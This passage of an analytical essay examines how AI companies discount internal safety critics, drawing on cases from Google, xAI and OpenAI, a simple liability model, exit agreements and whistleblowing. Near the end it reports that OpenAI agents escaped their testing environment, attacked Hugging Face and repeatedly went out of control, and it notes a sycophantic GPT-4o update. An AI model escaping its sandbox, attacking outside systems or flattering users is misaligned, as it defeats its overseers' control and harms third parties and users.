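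Engineers had a similar advantage in the companies that Metcalf and colleagues studied. Staff sometimes treated engineers as the best judges of whether a hypothetical harm was realistic, so engineers could dismiss it. A senior research leader said that people would skip an ethics process if it was "a massive roadblock that adds no value". A useless process should be skipped, but the people it delays are poor judges of whether it is useless.

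The evidence that colleagues turn on the critic personally is weaker. Ali and colleagues' interviewees found most of the product staff they dealt with agreeable, and the woman who was told there was no time before the launch added that nobody had been antagonistic. Some teams did react defensively, and a Black woman in the study compared some of the hostility she met to racist internet forums. Many of Rakova and colleagues' participants said that responsible AI could be a "taboo topic" where they worked. Some critics therefore do meet personal hostility, but teams can also set objections aside without it because of a deadline.

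Many colleagues who had not turned against ethics staff had still never consulted them. One director told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed his company's fairness team. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew whether their companies had a responsible AI team. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of such a team. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics staff did build, and the intern had three bosses in three months.

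Some critics adapt by changing how they talk. One woman who had worked on ethics at several companies rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and told them instead that she wanted to help them make a better product. This diplomatic approach often seems to have worked, but it doesn't help when a product works exactly as intended and should not exist. Another worker left his company because he expected to be the one to discover a problem near a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. Several interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning.

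These studies have small samples, and both Ali and colleagues and Rakova and colleagues recruited partly through referrals, so participants may have known and agreed with one another. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. The studies therefore probably miss the most frightened critics, as well as most of the managers who could have said that a particular objection was foolish. None of the studies checked whether the objections were correct.

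The interviews also predate the safety frameworks that AI developers use today. Metcalf and colleagues applied Vaughan's idea to Silicon Valley and noted that NASA had at least defined the losses it would not tolerate, while technology companies had no such formal limits. The newer frameworks set these limits only for catastrophic harms, so an employee who worries about bias is still in much the same position as the people interviewed.

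### Google's Bard

Google's launch of its chatbot Bard in March 2023 is a good test because journalists saw internal documents and the manager at the centre of the dispute replied. The success of OpenAI's ChatGPT had led Google to declare a "code red" in December 2022. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation carried by Insurance Journal, reports that Jen Gennai, who led Google's responsible innovation group, told her staff that month that they might have to compromise to speed up releases. Google scored products on their readiness for release, and she said that child safety still required 100% but that 80 or 85% might be enough for fairness.

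Staff who tested Bard found that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash. In February an employee wrote to an internal group that Bard was "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people saw the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

Two of Gennai's reviewers recommended in March that Google block Bard's release. Two people familiar with the process said Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a *New York Times* story reprinted by Communications Today. Gennai disputed this account, saying she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the list. She said the reviewers were not supposed to say whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment. She also told Bloomberg that the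 decision was not hers alone, since she had passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers.

If the anonymous sources are right, this was dilution. Gennai's version is more innocent. She does not deny removing the recommendation, but says that making one was outside the reviewers' job because Google had called the product an experiment. Google's leaders reportedly expected that label to make the public more forgiving. On her account, it also meant that the people who had examined Bard most closely could list its dangers but could not say that it was unready, because that judgment belonged to someone else.

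Other parts of the sequence fit less well. Bloomberg's sources said Google had told safety and ethics staff not to get in the way of its new AI tools, and that speaking up had come to seem futile. One former employee said managers discouraged work on fairness because it interfered with "real work", and that this affected a performance review. In these accounts, managers treated staff as obstacles. But neither investigation reported that Google attributed the two reviewers' objection to their temperament or loyalty. Google also said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of the internal debates, so the critics may have changed the launch without stopping it.

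Reviewers at Google seem to have remained in a weak position after Bard. A former employee told Fox Business that during work on Gemini, Google's later AI system, reviewers could ask product teams to run tests, but the teams could refuse (Fox Business' *Former Google employee*). This is one anonymous account, but it is consistent with Bloomberg's report that most ethics reviews at Google were voluntary.

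### Safety as censorship at xAI

Two former employees of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, told The Verge that staff were unhappy with the company's attitude to safety. One of them claimed that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship and that there was "zero safety whatsoever", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by February 2026 xAI had lost two co-founders and at least six other researchers within weeks. One of the co-founders, Jimmy Ba, had led research and safety. The company was already under scrutiny because people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make more than a million sexualised images, some of them of real women and minors (*Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?*).

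Musk said that some of the departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution". In response to the charge about safety, he said that safety was everyone's job at xAI and dismissed separate safety departments as powerless bodies that exist to reassure outsiders. He added that his companies Tesla and SpaceX have no safety team.

Musk's criticism of powerless departments is fair, and many of the ethics workers in the interview studies would agree. His alternative, making safety everyone's job, is less convincing, because a company still needs someone responsible for saying that a model isn't ready. Rakova and colleagues found that when nobody clearly owned this work, people who raised a concern were asked whose job it was, and the work went undone.

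If the former employees are right about Musk's view, xAI's critics had a harder task than Google's. A manager who sees a safety test as a delay might change his mind if the test becomes quicker, but one who sees it as censorship objects to its purpose, and better evidence of harm may only convince him that the critic is a more determined censor. However, the claim about Musk's motives comes from anonymous former staff, and all accounts of it trace to one report in The Verge. Musk may also have had particular restrictions in mind. Some limits on chatbots are excessive, and a person can say so without opposing safety in general.

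Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that he repeatedly complained to his supervisors about Grok's safety and that the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leaders (Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)). This is only one side's account, but the lawsuit may produce firmer evidence.

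### When the critic really is an obstacle

Managers sometimes have good reason to call a critic an obstacle. Some objections are wrong, and others can never be satisfied because the critic would respond to every new test by asking for another. An evaluator whose job is to look for harm can also easily forget the people a product would help, since nobody asks her to count them.

Managers also learn from experience. If an evaluator has predicted disaster before each of the last five launches and none has followed, it is reasonable to give her sixth warning less weight. The Challenger disaster shows the danger of this reasoning, since every earlier shuttle mission had returned safely. But if managers ignored evaluators' past false alarms, they could not learn whose judgment to trust.

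Caution also has drawbacks. Google had built a chatbot called Meena by 2020 and judged it too risky to release. Hummel argues in *The Dangers Of Google's A.I. Caution* that such hesitation let Microsoft take the lead. Some Google staff thought Bard had been checked enough and was safer than competing chatbots. If they were right, holding it back might only have left the public with worse products.

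The usual example of excessive caution is the release of GPT-2, a language model that was weak by later standards. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but at first published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Many researchers accused the company of seeking publicity, and some complained that they could not study the full model without access to it. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

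The fears about GPT-2 look exaggerated now, although nine quiet months cannot show what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model on the first day. The way the caution ended is more instructive. In February, OpenAI promised to revisit its decision within six months. In May it listed factors it would consider, including signs of misuse and the likelihood that others would build a similar model. It set no precise threshold, but people outside the company could see what sort of evidence would favour release. As a result, OpenAI set aside a warning that was probably mistaken and released the full model after a nine-month delay.

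A manager can ask any internal critic what evidence would satisfy her. The evaluator who raised the medication problem might answer that she would support the launch if the final version endorsed stopping treatment in fewer than one in a thousand simulated conversations with delusional users. Her manager can then work out what that test would cost and argue about the number. He has some grounds for calling her an obstacle if the chatbot passes and she asks for something new without a good reason, but much weaker grounds if he refuses to run the test.

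The question can be unfair, though. The testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off could not have named a threshold, because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and they did not know exactly what was wrong. A critic in that position can reasonably ask for a limited amount of time to find out. A manager could also use the question to trap a critic, by demanding a precise standard that the critic lacks the computing power or staff to develop.

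Some critics object to the whole idea of a product, and no test result would answer their objection. Several of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed had met cases where the right solution was to leave AI out of a feature. Groups at a workshop that Rakova and colleagues ran recommended giving people at many levels, including individual employees, a veto that nobody could overrule. Such a veto would protect a lone critic who was right, but mistaken critics could use it too. It seems better to hear objections to the whole idea before the company starts building, when it can still abandon the idea easily and has no launch date to meet.

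Managers should also have to say what result would make them postpone the launch. If they cannot name one, the evaluator cannot meet the burden of proof, whatever she finds.

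## Why companies have an incentive to discount safety findings

A company can lose money by acting on a safety finding, even when the finding is correct and the public would gain from the delay. Delaying a launch costs the company money immediately, while the harm is uncertain and would fall largely on other people. Competitors also put pressure on it to release quickly. Its staff often earn more when products ship and the shares rise, and its lawyers know that a written warning may later appear in court. These incentives may explain why some managers cannot say what would postpone a launch.

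These incentives can influence people who do not want to hide anything. A manager who would never delete a finding may still prefer to believe that the evaluator exaggerated.

### Competition for release dates

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, on 13 May 2024. *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) reports that the company chose this date because it knew Google would present new AI features at its developer conference the next day. It also reports that safety teams pleaded for more time with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches for them, but this time she said the date could not change. OpenAI denies this account and says that only its safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

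Accounts differ on how long the testers had. According to a *Washington Post* report carried by the Sun Journal, they fitted the evaluations into one week, and OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. One of Kahn and colleagues' sources said the testers had nine days, with people working more than 20 hours a day. The difference probably matters little, since a working week plus the weekends on either side lasts nine days, and the sources may have counted preparation differently.

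Both figures seem to describe only the final round of safety assessments, since other testing took much longer. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) records that more than 100 outside red-teamers tested successive versions of the model from early March to late June. Their work began about two months before the launch and continued after it, while OpenAI was still holding back certain multimedia features for further safety work.

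But testing an early version of a model cannot establish that the final version is safe, so the final round mattered. A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, told the *Post* that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though he admitted that the timing was "squeezed". Kahn and colleagues' source said that the testing was not entirely finished or verified at launch, although the safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe. The two accounts conflict on whether testing was complete, which is harder to reconcile than the difference between a week and nine days.

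The preparedness team had planned for a tight schedule. In April it agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. It also rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The fallback was a good idea because OpenAI could have kept its launch date even after a bad result. But it could only help with problems that the team found within the week, and the team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. OpenAI later promised to allow more time in future.

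A possible problem with GPT-4o came to light after its launch. According to Kahn and colleagues' source, a safety researcher had told colleagues that the model might deserve a "high" rating for persuasion, its ability to change people's minds. OpenAI had rated it "medium", the highest rating its rules then allowed for a released model. OpenAI says the higher scores came from a flawed test. That may well be true, but accepting the scores would have meant admitting that it had broken its own rule. OpenAI has since removed persuasion from its framework, so a similar result would no longer threaten a launch in the same way.

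Testing times then seem to have shortened further. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days with its new model o3, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper had spoken to eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers (TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025)). Sources said the company wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

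Automation makes it misleading to compare months with days, but it cannot explain why OpenAI left out some tests. The company had committed to testing for misuse by training its models further on selected data to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI said that no standard required such training and that it documented its methods openly. A former technical employee also criticised the company for testing checkpoints, which are unfinished versions of a model. OpenAI said these were nearly identical to the versions it released.

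It is hard to tell whether evaluators had more time in 2026. OpenAI promises to publish the scope and results of its tests, but that promise does not require it to say how many days the tests took. It held back Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra that year over safety concerns, but the delays do not show how much of the extra time went to testing.

A company that wants to test for longer also has trouble trusting its competitors to do the same. Miles Brundage, who led an OpenAI team preparing for more advanced AI, wrote when he left in October 2024 that companies struggle to make credible safety commitments and to verify one another's. According to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024), he thought this encouraged them to cut corners.

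### A small model of delay

Brundage also blamed a mismatch between private and public interests. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the mismatch.

Suppose that delaying a launch costs the company an amount B and reduces the probability of some harm by r. The harm would cost everyone, including the company, a total of H. The company would bear a share s of that total, through compensation, fines and lost customers. If it considers only money, it delays only if

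r × s × H > B

Society bears the whole harm. If only the company loses from the delay, society gains from it whenever r × H is greater than B.

Suppose a delay costs the company $20 million (B), the possible harm is $5 billion (H), and the delay lowers the probability of that harm by 0.01 (r), say from 2% to 1%. The delay prevents an expected $50 million in harm, so society is $30 million better off. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the harm, the delay saves it an expected $5 million. Waiting would leave the company an expected $15 million worse off, so it launches.

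The table keeps everything else the same and changes the company's share of the harm.

| Company's share (s) | Expected saving from delay | Result after paying for the delay | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 million | $15 million loss | Launch |
| 30% | $15 million | $5 million loss | Launch |
| 40% | $20 million | No gain or loss | Either |
| 50% | $25 million | $5 million gain | Delay |
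| 100% | $50 million | $30 million gain | Delay |

Liability law changes the share of the harm that the company pays for. If courts make it pay for more than 40%, the company has a reason to delay the launch, even though the product is no more dangerous than before. This is difficult in practice because victims may not know what harmed them or may be unable to prove it, and a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

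The easiest number to dispute is r. A finance team can estimate B from the revenue it expects, but r is an evaluator's judgment of how much a delay would reduce the probability of an already unlikely event. Suppose the company would bear half the harm, so it ought to delay. A manager could then persuade his colleagues, without denying that the danger exists, that the delay would cut the probability by only half a percentage point. The company's expected saving would fall from $25 million to $12.5 million, and launching would become the profitable choice again.

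Competition raises B, the company's cost of waiting, and liability may then be too weak to make it wait. Suppose waiting now costs the company $60 million, of which $50 million is profit that would go to a rival. If the rival serves those customers equally well and safely, society loses only $10 million from the delay and still avoids $50 million of expected harm. But the company would launch even if it had to pay for all the harm, because waiting would cost it $60 million and save it only $50 million. A rule that made both companies wait might work better, since neither could then take the other's customers.

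Real decisions are more complicated than this. Deaths are hard to put a dollar value on, and executives may refuse to endanger people no matter how profitable it would be.

### Why evaluators' successes are hard to see

Suppose the company delays the launch, and the probability of harm falls from 2% to 1%. The launch then goes well, as it very probably would have without the delay. The evaluator's colleagues can see the cost of the delay in the accounts, but she cannot show them an accident that the delay prevented. Even with careful records, a company would struggle to show that delays worked. It would have to compare more than two thousand delayed launches with as many hurried ones to have a good chance of detecting so small a difference.

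An uneventful launch also makes hurried testing look adequate. OpenAI defended its rating of GPT-4o partly by saying that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely. That is reasonable evidence against frequent, obvious dangers but weak evidence about persuasion, because a user whom a chatbot has nudged towards a conspiracy theory is unlikely to notice or complain. After several uneventful launches, a company may come to regard hurried testing as normal, which is how the normalization of deviance begins.

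Some safety successes do leave evidence. While testing GPT-4o, OpenAI found that the model occasionally imitated the user's voice. According to OpenAI's system card, the company restricted the model to preset voices and added a detector that ends the conversation if the model's voice changes. The fault was specific and anyone could hear it, and engineers could show that they had fixed it.

Evaluators who make a rare disaster slightly less likely can't demonstrate that result as easily as evaluators who find a common fault. A company that rewards evaluators for the faults they find will therefore tend to get a lot of work on common faults and too little on rare, serious ones. It could instead judge them on the quality of their tests, but someone senior would have to understand the tests well enough.

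### Rewards for shipping products

An employee may gain from a launch even when the company as a whole would do better to wait. Suppose a product manager gets a $50,000 bonus if her product ships this quarter, and owns $1 million of the company's shares, which would lose a fifth of their value in a disaster. A delay that cuts the probability of that disaster by one percentage point is worth $2,000 to her as a shareholder, but it costs her the bonus. She may also have changed jobs by the time anything goes wrong. Many people in her position would report the danger anyway, but they would be acting against their own financial interest.

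Share ownership ought to make employees care about damage that takes years to appear. But the value of a private company's shares depends heavily on what investors will pay in the next funding round, which may be only weeks away.

OpenAI was trying to raise as much as $7 billion when it launched its o1 model in September 2024. A source told Kahn and colleagues that Sam Altman had insisted on a quick release largely to show potential investors that OpenAI was still ahead. Many of the teams under Murati thought o1 was not ready, and some staff thought it was not safe enough, but the company overruled them. OpenAI responded with a statement from Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, members of the board's safety committee, who said the release had demonstrated rigorous evaluation and that OpenAI had delivered o1 safely.

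On this account, the leadership heard the objections and launched anyway, so it overrode its critics rather than suppressing them. The two directors may also be right that o1 was safe, but in their statement they did not address the allegation about investors. A chief executive can reasonably consider what investors think, but investors' enthusiasm for a model is not evidence that it is safe.

### The legal risk of a written warning

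A written warning can prove that a company knew of a danger, which makes it easier for a court to find negligence or award heavier damages. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman relies on several such statements. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reports that the suit quotes an email in which Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, told the directors that the company was "going off the rails on its mission". The suit also cites the preparedness team's admission that the testing of GPT-4o was "squeezed".

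Florida alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time with GPT-4o. Kahn and colleagues' source said Murati told them the date could not change. Both accounts could be true if Murati was passing on Altman's decision, but Florida still has to prove its version.

Liability gives a company more reason to act on an evaluator's written warning, because a jury may one day read it, but it also gives the company a reason to discourage such warnings from being written. A lawyer may suggest that an evaluator telephone instead of sending an email, or a manager may decline to pay for a study that could produce embarrassing results. In the model, the company lowers its share of the harm by choosing to know less.

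This can happen without bad faith. Lawyers often have good reason to ask people to write carefully, since a guess in a hurried email can look like an established fact years later. A company with no records may struggle to prove that it took reasonable care. But when the preparedness representative told a newspaper that the process had gone badly and that his team was rethinking it, a state attorney general used the admission against his employer. Other companies may conclude that he should have kept quiet.

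### The case for speed

There are also good arguments for releasing products quickly. Laboratory tests cover the situations testers think of, but users encounter others. In the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI acknowledges that its audio tests may not have captured how the model would behave with background noise or with people talking over one another. A company can find such faults while they affect few people by first releasing a product to a limited group, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's advanced voice mode.

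The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 partly supports this argument, since it had passed OpenAI's tests, and running them for several more weeks might have found nothing. But OpenAI released the update to the general public, and some of its own testers already had doubts.

Limited release also works only if somebody pays attention to the results. In Microsoft's Indian trial, the warning on the company forum got only a confused reply.

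OpenAI's Sam Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have also written that AI will be safer if many people can use it and help society adapt, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). They compare this with cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people went on driving. The comparison suits harms that appear gradually and can be repaired. It is much less reassuring about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because thousands of people might die before society could adapt.

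OpenAI has also cited GPT-2, arguing in 2025 that its fears of misuse had proved overblown and that many of its staff had wrongly expected human-level AI to arrive in one sudden leap (Fortune, 2025). Brundage accused the company of rewriting its safety history. His criticism has merit, because OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and looked for misuse along the way. The episode therefore supports staged release more than fast release.

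A delay can also hurt the people who would have used the product. If a chatbot helps someone recognise the early signs of a stroke, most of the benefit goes to that person and very little to the company. Society may then lose more than B from a delay, and a company could be too cautious as well as too reckless.

Releasing a product in stages often addresses both concerns. The company starts earning money and helping users sooner, so it gives up less by being cautious, and it exposes fewer people to faults it has not yet found. An executive who defends an early launch on these grounds should be willing to limit the first group of users.

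### Incentives that favour caution

Safety researchers are scarce and can take their skills to a competitor, so companies that need them should worry about losing them. Leike and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, both left for Anthropic in 2024, and Kahn and colleagues reported that nearly half of OpenAI's safety researchers had resigned within six months. But some remaining staff said they hoped for less conflict now that colleagues they considered overly worried about safety were leaving. Departures can therefore reduce the pressure for caution inside a company, even as they make it harder to recruit.

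Reputation also matters, especially after a public failure. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra and delayed training runs until new safeguards were ready. This is strong evidence that AI companies don't always put speed first, because OpenAI publicly delayed some of its most important work.

But the pauses followed a harm everybody could see. After the attack, nobody at OpenAI could easily dismiss the danger as speculative, and a second incident would have harmed the company far more than the first. In the model's terms, both r and s had gone up. An evaluator who warns privately about something that has never happened has neither advantage, so the pauses are much weaker evidence of how a company would treat her.

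Legal pressure on OpenAI has also grown. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states filed coordinated lawsuits against the company in October 2026, with many claims similar to those Meta had settled in August. People have also filed more than 30 lawsuits against OpenAI over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Reuters, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*). OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy and said it had strengthened ChatGPT's safeguards. Some American legislators want to require independent security audits.

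California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The case concerns harm done while OpenAI was still testing its models, before any launch decision. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The Attorney General also objects that governments, businesses and the public must "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. A low value of s in the model represents this same problem.

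The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped from their testing environment. If people at OpenAI saw the signs and carried on, they discounted a safety finding, but if nobody noticed them, the company had a serious monitoring problem instead.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court has ruled on the state's claims.

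The fines alone might not change OpenAI's calculations much. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The total could be far larger if the court counted, for example, every customer OpenAI was found to have misled.

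California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could considerably raise the share of the harm the company bears. The state wants a court order requiring OpenAI to test and develop its models safely, which the company would have to obey even when delay cost it more than it expected to save.

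## Contracts, publication review and disbanded safety teams

A company can limit internal criticism without dismissing the critics. It can include terms in exit agreements that bar departing employees from speaking out, hold back a critic's research, or break up the critic's team. These measures also have ordinary business uses, so they are harder to recognise as suppression than a dismissal is.

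### OpenAI's exit agreement

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI received exit papers containing a non-disparagement clause. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who revealed the agreement, as writing that it bound them for life and that even admitting it existed violated it. Because of this secrecy, recruits could not find out what OpenAI would ask them to sign when they left, and outsiders could not tell whether former employees were quiet because they were content.

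Many companies use non-disparagement clauses, but they usually pay for them with severance that the departing employee would not otherwise get. OpenAI instead threatened to take away vested equity, which employees had already earned. Its termination letter gave them 60 days to sign a release of claims, which is a promise not to sue, if they wanted to keep that equity. The exit papers also included the non-disparagement clause, so employees who signed gave up the right to criticise OpenAI. Those who refused risked losing equity that could be worth millions of dollars, according to AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024), which describes the threat as fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley.

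Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in April 2024. He told *The New York Times* that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, and that he was prepared to lose all of it. Few people could afford to do the same, so relying on employees to give up most of their savings is a poor safeguard.

After Vox published its first report on 17 May, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then obtained company documents which, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms. His signature does not prove that he knew, because executives sign many documents without studying every clause. He may also be right that OpenAI never carried out the threat, but it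 did not need to if people signed.

The company reversed its policy within a week of the first report. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and that it would not enforce the non-disparagement clauses. It also removed the clauses from its standard exit papers and released people who had already signed, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them.

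That June, one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, about alleged restrictions on reports to the authorities as well as on public criticism. KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a law firm's press release, says they alleged that OpenAI's contracts stopped employees from taking legitimate concerns to federal regulators. A follow-up letter to the SEC's chair alleged that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to the authorities, and that they had to give up any reward for doing so. Federal rules forbid companies to impede such reports. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, which are reports that employers cannot legally punish.

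Senator Chuck Grassley said OpenAI's practices appeared to have a "chilling effect" on whistleblowers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman about the non-disclosure agreements. A lawyer for the whistleblowers said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post reported in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* that it could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. The SEC generally keeps its investigations confidential, so its silence is little evidence of whether it is investigating. OpenAI has admitted that the equity provision should never have existed, but the claim that its contracts were illegal remains an allegation.

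### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter calling for wider changes. Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was too narrow, because it covers illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

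1. Not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested pay.
2. To provide an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To let employees raise concerns publicly, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

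The fourth demand is the most contentious. An employee could decide that the internal process had failed simply because the decision went against her, and the confidential information she then released might include a method for making a weapon. The signatories partly anticipated this objection by accepting that employees should avoid releasing secrets unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one exists. But someone still has to judge whether that process is adequate, and a company and its critic will rarely agree.

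OpenAI had already dropped its non-disparagement clauses when the letter appeared. It has since published its policy on raising concerns and set up a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. In October 2024 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly, and not to make anyone hide that such a clause exists. These commitments largely meet the first demand and partly meet the second. Neither company promised to tolerate the publication of confidential information, which the fourth demand would require.

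Six of the thirteen signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of a leading AI company to sign by name. OpenAI had promised less than two weeks earlier not to enforce its old clauses, but staff who depend on a company for their salary and future shares have other reasons to be careful.

### Who decides what researchers may publish

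Companies usually review their researchers' papers before publication. Companies can properly use this review to remove trade secrets and dangerous details, and they may also catch mistakes. But they can also use it to block findings because they are embarrassing, and outsiders seldom learn about papers that were never published.

The best-known dispute of this kind began at Google in 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, had written a paper with several colleagues. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" discussed the energy large language models consume and the biases they absorb from collections of text too large for anyone to check. In November, managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She asked who had reviewed it and what they objected to, and said that she would otherwise arrange a date to leave. Google replied that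 it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. She says she never resigned and that Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before their deadline, although Google required two weeks. He also said the paper ignored relevant work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's supporters at Google responded that the company often approved papers at short notice.

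Dean's second criticism may have been fair, but authors can normally fix a gap in their references by adding some, so it would have justified a request for revisions much better than a demand for withdrawal. That December, Reuters also reported that Google had introduced an extra review for sensitive topics, and that managers had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. This lends some support to Gebru's view that the paper's message was the problem, though it does not show why the managers rejected her paper in particular. If they hoped to keep it quiet, they failed, because it appeared in March 2021 and the dispute probably brought it many more readers.

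When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he wrote that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important because so many people at the company now reviewed its publications from so many angles. He accepted that a company may reasonably impose some limits, and noted that he had helped write OpenAI's own, but said they had become too much for him. OpenAI said it supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry.

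When the economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in 2025, he described in a parting message a tension between rigorous research and acting as an advocacy arm for the company, *Wired* reported. Other sources told the magazine they believed OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms. In a memo to staff, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. OpenAI also pointed out that it had hired a chief economist and broadened its economic research.

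Brundage described a slow and burdensome process, which is a reason to leave but not evidence that anyone suppressed a finding. The complaint that *Wired* attributed to Cunningham is closer to suppression because it is about which results get published. Kwon's reply doesn't really answer it, since a company that builds solutions can still publish research showing why they are needed. OpenAI could answer the charge better by publishing some economic research with unwelcome conclusions.

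### When a safety team disappears

Companies often reorganise their staff, and a safety team need not be permanent. Whether disbanding one removes a check on the company depends on who inherits its work, people, computing power and authority. A loss of authority is the easiest to miss. For example, every researcher may keep her job and her subject but lose the right to ask for more tests.

OpenAI founded its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike led the team. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. The company said it would integrate the team's work into its wider research, and John Schulman led that work until he too left in August.

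OpenAI therefore kept some of the team's members and much of its subject matter, at least for a while. But sources told Fortune that the team had never received its promised share of computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. If so, the company had weakened the team well before disbanding it. OpenAI lost a protected research programme and two senior people with the standing to argue for it, but not a formal veto over launches, which the team did not have.

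OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which Altman initially led, oversees safety decisions and does not do technical research. It therefore could not have taken over most of the Superalignment team's work, although The Indian Express' *After superalignment and AGI Readiness, OpenAI shutters the mission alignment team* describes it as that team's replacement.

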